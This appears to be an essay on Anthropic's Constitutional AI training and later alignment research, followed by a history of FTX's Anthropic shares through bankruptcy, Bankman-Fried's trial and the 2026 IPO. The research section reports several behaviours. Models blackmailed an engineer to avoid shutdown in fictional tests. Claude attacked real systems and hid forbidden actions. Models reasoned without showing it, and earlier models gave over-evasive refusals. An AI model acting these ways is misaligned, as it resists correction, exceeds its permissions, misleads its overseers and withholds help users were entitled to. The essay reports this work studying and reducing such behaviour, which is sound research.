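In the first stage, the researchers gave red-teaming prompts to an assistant trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then told the assistant to point out what was harmful in its reply and to rewrite it. In the new reply, the assistant calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle each time. They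 then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, that model generated two replies to each harmful prompt. The team gave another language model the conversation and one of the principles, with a multiple-choice question about which reply was better. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the label, so a label might favor one reply by 70% to 30%. The team combined these comparisons with the human ones on helpfulness, trained a preference model on all of them, and then trained a policy as before.

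This supplied much of what the red-teaming data had lacked. The rewritten replies are examples of good answers to harmful requests, and the later comparisons are between replies from a model already trained on them. In tests with human workers, the new models were less harmful than the old kind at the same level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found them "virtually never evasive".

Part of this improvement came from a change in the test. Anthropic now told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The team acknowledged that this put the older kind of policy at a disadvantage, because it had learned from workers who received no such instruction. The team also changed its explanation of the evasiveness slightly. In December it mainly blamed workers for rewarding evasive replies, and mentioned the rule of picking the more harmful reply as another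 possible cause. The new method changed both, so the experiments cannot show which mattered more.

When trained for too long, the new policies became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts. Training with an AI judge can evidently push a policy into empty reassurance, much as training with human judges can. The problem was easier to correct with an AI judge, because the researchers could rewrite some principles to discourage overreaction and did not have to collect new judgements from workers.

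The December paper also weakened one argument for publishing preference data. The researchers pointed out that tens of thousands of labels reveal little about a developer's aims, even when they are public, because nobody can sum up their combined effect. By contrast, anyone can read the paper's 16 principles. Anthropic had chosen these rather casually, for research purposes, and the team wrote that a larger group of people should develop better ones.

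### From chat to agents

Human feedback on conversations was still important to Anthropic three years after the first paper. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the data used to make the Claude 4 models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat data of this type, with no examples of a model using software tools. That data had been enough while people mainly talked to Claude, but not once Claude began to work as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own.

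The failure appeared in fictional tests where a model could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the existing safety training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than encouraged the behaviour. In those situations, the model probably relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

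The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting temptation in similar situations, reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers also tried selecting the examples with the preference model from their human-feedback training, but this worked even less well, apparently because the preference model was inaccurate in such situations. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had worried about preference models scoring replies unlike any in their training data, and this problem had now appeared in a much more capable system.

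Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) brought it down to about 1%. The team then tried a different kind of data, 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This worked as well as the larger set and did better on a broader test of behaviour. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (by now a much longer description of how Claude should behave).

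Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on models that were no longer its newest, but the results are fairly clear. Examples of good behaviour often teach a model how to act in similar situations, while explanations of why the behaviour is good help more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

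Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), was less optimistic. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and thinks that alignment training still often fails to carry over to new settings. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. The interpretability team now works partly on explaining such behaviour and predicting how training will affect a model's behaviour. The workers of 2022 could judge only what a model wrote. A model's writing is becoming a less complete guide to its reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

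## FTX's shares in Anthropic, from purchase to sale

Models with 52 billion parameters are expensive to train, and Anthropic's largest source of money was FTX, Bankman-Fried's business, which put in $500 million of the $580 million Series B. This $500 million was 71% of all the money Anthropic had raised by April 2022.

### What FTX bought

*Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of how the deal began. Dario Amodei and Bankman-Fried moved in the same technology circles and shared a concern about powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances introduced them soon after Amodei left OpenAI.

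The formal buyer was an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay, which paid the $500 million in October 2021, according to a court filing reported by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the crypto publication Decrypt, links the buyer to Alameda and reports that the money was committed in October 2021 and converted into about 44.54 million preferred shares when the Series B took place in 2022. If both accounts are right, Anthropic had FTX's money about six months before it announced the round, while it was working towards the paper of 12 April.

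The shares cost about $11.23 each and made up about 13.6% of the company. At that price, Anthropic was worth nearly $3.7 billion.

The shares had no voting rights. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that this was true of all Series B stock. Amodei later told the newsletter Big Technology that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit, as someone who expected a lot from AI and cared about safety, but that there were enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him only non-voting shares. Amodei said that Bankman-Fried's behaviour had been far worse than the red flags suggested.

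Amodei said this years after FTX collapsed, when any founder would want to have been wary of it, so the terms of the deal are better evidence. Anthropic took most of its money from one investor without giving that investor any formal control. But the restriction also covered the other Series B investors, so it is unclear from the terms how much of this was due to distrust. Amazon and Google, which later invested far more, also had no voting shares, according to Israel.

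### What the money paid for

Anthropic said the round would pay for large-scale computing for research, but it did not publish a budget. Big Technology reports that the company tried to stay below 150 employees until it launched its Claude chatbot in July 2023. Even at an assumed $500,000 per person per year, 150 employees would have cost $75 million annually, so most of the $580 million was probably available for computing.

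FTX's investment largely paid for the first Claude. Amodei says that Anthropic had no revenue at the beginning of 2023, so customers cannot have paid for a model released that March. Google had also invested by then, but its stake of about $300 million became public only in February 2023, when most of the development must already have been done. It is impossible to trace the money to particular training runs, but without FTX's investment, Anthropic would have had about $204 million from its first two rounds and would have needed another large investor or a smaller research programme.

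### How customers' money reached Alameda

FTX's customers thought the exchange was holding their deposits. But in its early years FTX had trouble getting its own bank accounts, and many customers sent their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda also had a special privilege that let its balance on the exchange fall billions of dollars below zero, so it could withdraw other customers' money. It spent some of this money on trading and repaying its lenders. Bankman-Fried also used customers' money for property, political donations and investments in other companies.

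The arrangement could last only while most customers did not withdraw their money. In early November 2022, a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth was in a digital token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with a shortfall of about $8 billion in its customer accounts.

A list of assets from FTX's last days included its Anthropic shares at $500 million, the price FTX had paid. An immediate sale at that price would have covered only about a sixteenth of FTX's shortfall. Shares in a private company are also slow to sell, but FTX had promised customers that they could withdraw their money at any time.

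### What the bankruptcy meant for Anthropic

Anthropic kept the money because FTX had bought shares rather than made a loan, and a shareholder that runs out of cash cannot make the company take the shares back. The shares passed to the FTX estate, meaning the bankrupt companies, run by a new chief executive, John Ray III, under the supervision of a Delaware court.

A bankruptcy estate can sometimes sue to recover a payment, mainly when the debtor received too little in return. Ray's team asked politicians and charities to return donations for this reason. But the estate already owned the Anthropic shares bought with the $500 million, and it chose to sell them. This was much better for creditors than getting the original sum back.

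In a November 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, people wondered whether FTX had held a majority of the votes and who might acquire them. One reply said the answer depended on company documents that were not public, and correctly suggested that the shares might carry no votes. The same person expected that the estate would find it very hard to recover anything close to the full $500 million.

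FTX's 13.6% stake carried no votes, so the estate's managers had no say in Anthropic's affairs and could not sell voting power to the highest bidder. Anthropic had a large shareholder that wanted to sell, but the eventual buyer could not use these shares to help choose the board.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation is harder to measure. Its largest investor had become one of the best-known fraud suspects in the United States, and both had close ties to effective altruism. Anthropic also lost an investor who might have funded its next round. But the connection did not deter other investors for long. By May 2024, Time reported, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google.

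### The trial and the appeals

Bankman-Fried went on trial in New York in October 2023. Amazon had agreed a few days earlier to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and FTX's shares were clearly worth much more than FTX had paid. The defence wanted the jury to know this, but the prosecutors objected and the judge, Lewis Kaplan, excluded the evidence.

The gain had no bearing on what the prosecutors had to prove, which was that Bankman-Fried took customers' money by deceiving them about what FTX would do with it. That crime is complete once the money is taken, whatever happens to it afterwards. Someone who empties a neighbour's bank account and bets the money on a winning horse has still stolen it, and the neighbour has borne the risk that the horse would lose. Evidence of the gain might also have encouraged jurors to acquit for an irrelevant reason, that customers could expect to be repaid.

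The defence had a reasonable complaint about how this worked in practice, because the jury heard that customers were missing billions but not that some of the assets might eventually cover part of the loss. Someone who believes there is enough money to repay everyone may also seem less like a thief. But a plan to repay people later does not excuse lying to get their money, and the prosecutors had other evidence of dishonesty, including falsified business records.

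The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Kaplan imposed the 25-year sentence in March 2024. According to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The judge refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for the possibility that some victims would recover money.

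A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. It rejected the argument that Kaplan's limits on the defence's evidence had made the trial unfair, and said Bankman-Fried had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank". Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the judges also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order. They found the evidence of fraud so strong that it did not matter whether he could have repaid every customer. The conviction still stood when ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reported on the case in August.

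Bankman-Fried still claims innocence. In *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview* (Li, 2026), he said he would welcome a pardon from President Trump but denied lobbying for one. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported an application for a pardon that same week. In October, he told The Economist that the debts had been paid, in an interview that Hindustan Times also published as *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026). This is true only in a limited sense. The estate's repayment plan offered most customers more than 100% of their claims, but it valued those claims at the very low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022. A customer who had held one bitcoin on FTX received much less than a bitcoin was worth at the time of payment.

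### The sales of 2024

By January 2024, FTX's stake in Anthropic had fallen from about 13.6% to 7.84%, although the estate had not sold any shares. Anthropic had diluted the stake by selling new shares to several other investors, so the estate's 44.54 million shares were now a smaller part of a more valuable company.

In early February, the estate asked the court for permission to sell. It wanted to sell while investors were enthusiastic about AI and to avoid further dilution, according to Unchained. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* reports that the estate asked for a quick decision and proposed to sell by auction or in private deals. The estate's lawyers kept their target price secret so that bidders would not use it as a ceiling.

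Some customers objected, arguing that Alameda had bought the shares with their deposits, so the shares belonged to them and not to FTX. A great deal of money could depend on this distinction, because an owner of the shares would benefit from any rise in their price, while a creditor has a claim to a fixed sum of dollars.

The judge nevertheless allowed the sale later that month. Press reports at the time valued Anthropic at either $15 billion or $18 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*. At those valuations, FTX's stake would have been worth roughly $1.2 billion or $1.4 billion.

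In March, the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, about $30 each. ATIC Third International Investment bought more than half of them, paying $500 million for 16.6 million shares, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* connects ATIC to Mubadala, an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. The estate had reportedly ruled out buyers from Saudi Arabia. Funds managed by Fidelity bought about 1.5 million shares, and the Ford Foundation also bought shares.

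Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had worked after university, bought 3.3 million shares for about $100 million. FTX's entire stake sold for $1.34 billion. Grigera Naón's article wrongly attributes that whole sum to Jane Street, although it also names other buyers.

The estate sold its remaining shares, roughly 15 million, in mid-2024 for $452 million, again at about $30 each. The two sales raised $1.34 billion, nearly 2.7 times what FTX had paid and about a sixth of what customers had lost.

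### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic's value has since risen so much that several publications have calculated what the estate gave up by selling. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied FTX's 7.84% stake by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to get $117.6 billion. As the article acknowledges, this figure leaves out later dilution. Anthropic kept issuing shares after January 2024, which would have reduced FTX's percentage further.

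Counting shares avoids this problem, because dilution changes a shareholder's percentage but not the number of shares. The count does need to be adjusted for a stock split. Anthropic split its Class A and Class N stock ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to 东方财富网 (East Money, 2026), a Chinese financial news site. A ten-for-one split replaces each share with ten worth a tenth as much, so FTX's 44.54 million shares would have become 445.4 million.

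Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public that November at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November. At the closing price, FTX's old stake was worth

445.4 million × $97.17 = $43.28 billion

Basis Desk gives the same figure, so its calculation must also include the ten-for-one split. Without the split, the result would be $4.3 billion.

Before the listing, Grigera Naón reported that a price of $78 per share would value Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Dilution would have reduced FTX's stake to about 2.5% of that total.

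| Date | Share of Anthropic | Value of the stake | Price per original share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2021–22 | about 13.6% | $500 million | $11.23 |
| Sales, 2024 | 7.84% in January | $1.34 billion | about $30 |
| First day of trading, November 2026 | about 2.5%, if kept | $43.28 billion | $971.70 |

On the same basis, Jane Street's purchase would be worth about $3.2 billion if the firm kept all of it, and ATIC's about $16 billion. The $43 billion figure is a value on paper. At that morning's opening price of $111.50, the stake would have been worth $49.7 billion, and trying to sell 445 million shares at once would probably have pushed the price down.

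In the New York Times interview that Grigera Naón describes, Bankman-Fried criticised the bankruptcy managers for selling the shares. His arithmetic is right, since $43 billion is almost four times the roughly $11 billion that customers, investors and lenders lost. The investment was also excellent, but that is not a defence against the fraud charge, because the customers had never agreed to make it.

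It is also a weak argument against the managers, who had to decide with what they knew in 2024. FTX owed its creditors cash, and many had been waiting for more than a year. The buyers paid $30 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, although by Amodei's account its revenue had just reached $100 million. A stronger competitor or a loss of interest in AI could have wiped out much of that value. If FTX had kept the shares, its creditors would have borne that loss, but their fixed claims would not have automatically entitled them to a gain.

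The estate could have kept some of the shares. It had asked the court for permission to sell them in portions at different times, and its lawyers had said in January 2024 that they expected to repay customers in full, based on November 2022 prices. A third of the shares would later have been worth about $14 billion. But unless the creditors had agreed, keeping them would have meant continuing to gamble with other people's money, even under court supervision.

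The estate also sold other assets before large rises. Basis Desk reports that it sold a $200,000 stake in Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, at cost in 2023. SpaceX later reportedly bought the company at a valuation of $60 billion. The estate also sold at least 25 million units of the cryptocurrency Solana in 2024 at about $64 each, and the price reached $293 the following January. These examples make the managers look unlucky or too cautious, but journalists have little reason to calculate what the estate saved by selling assets that later fell.
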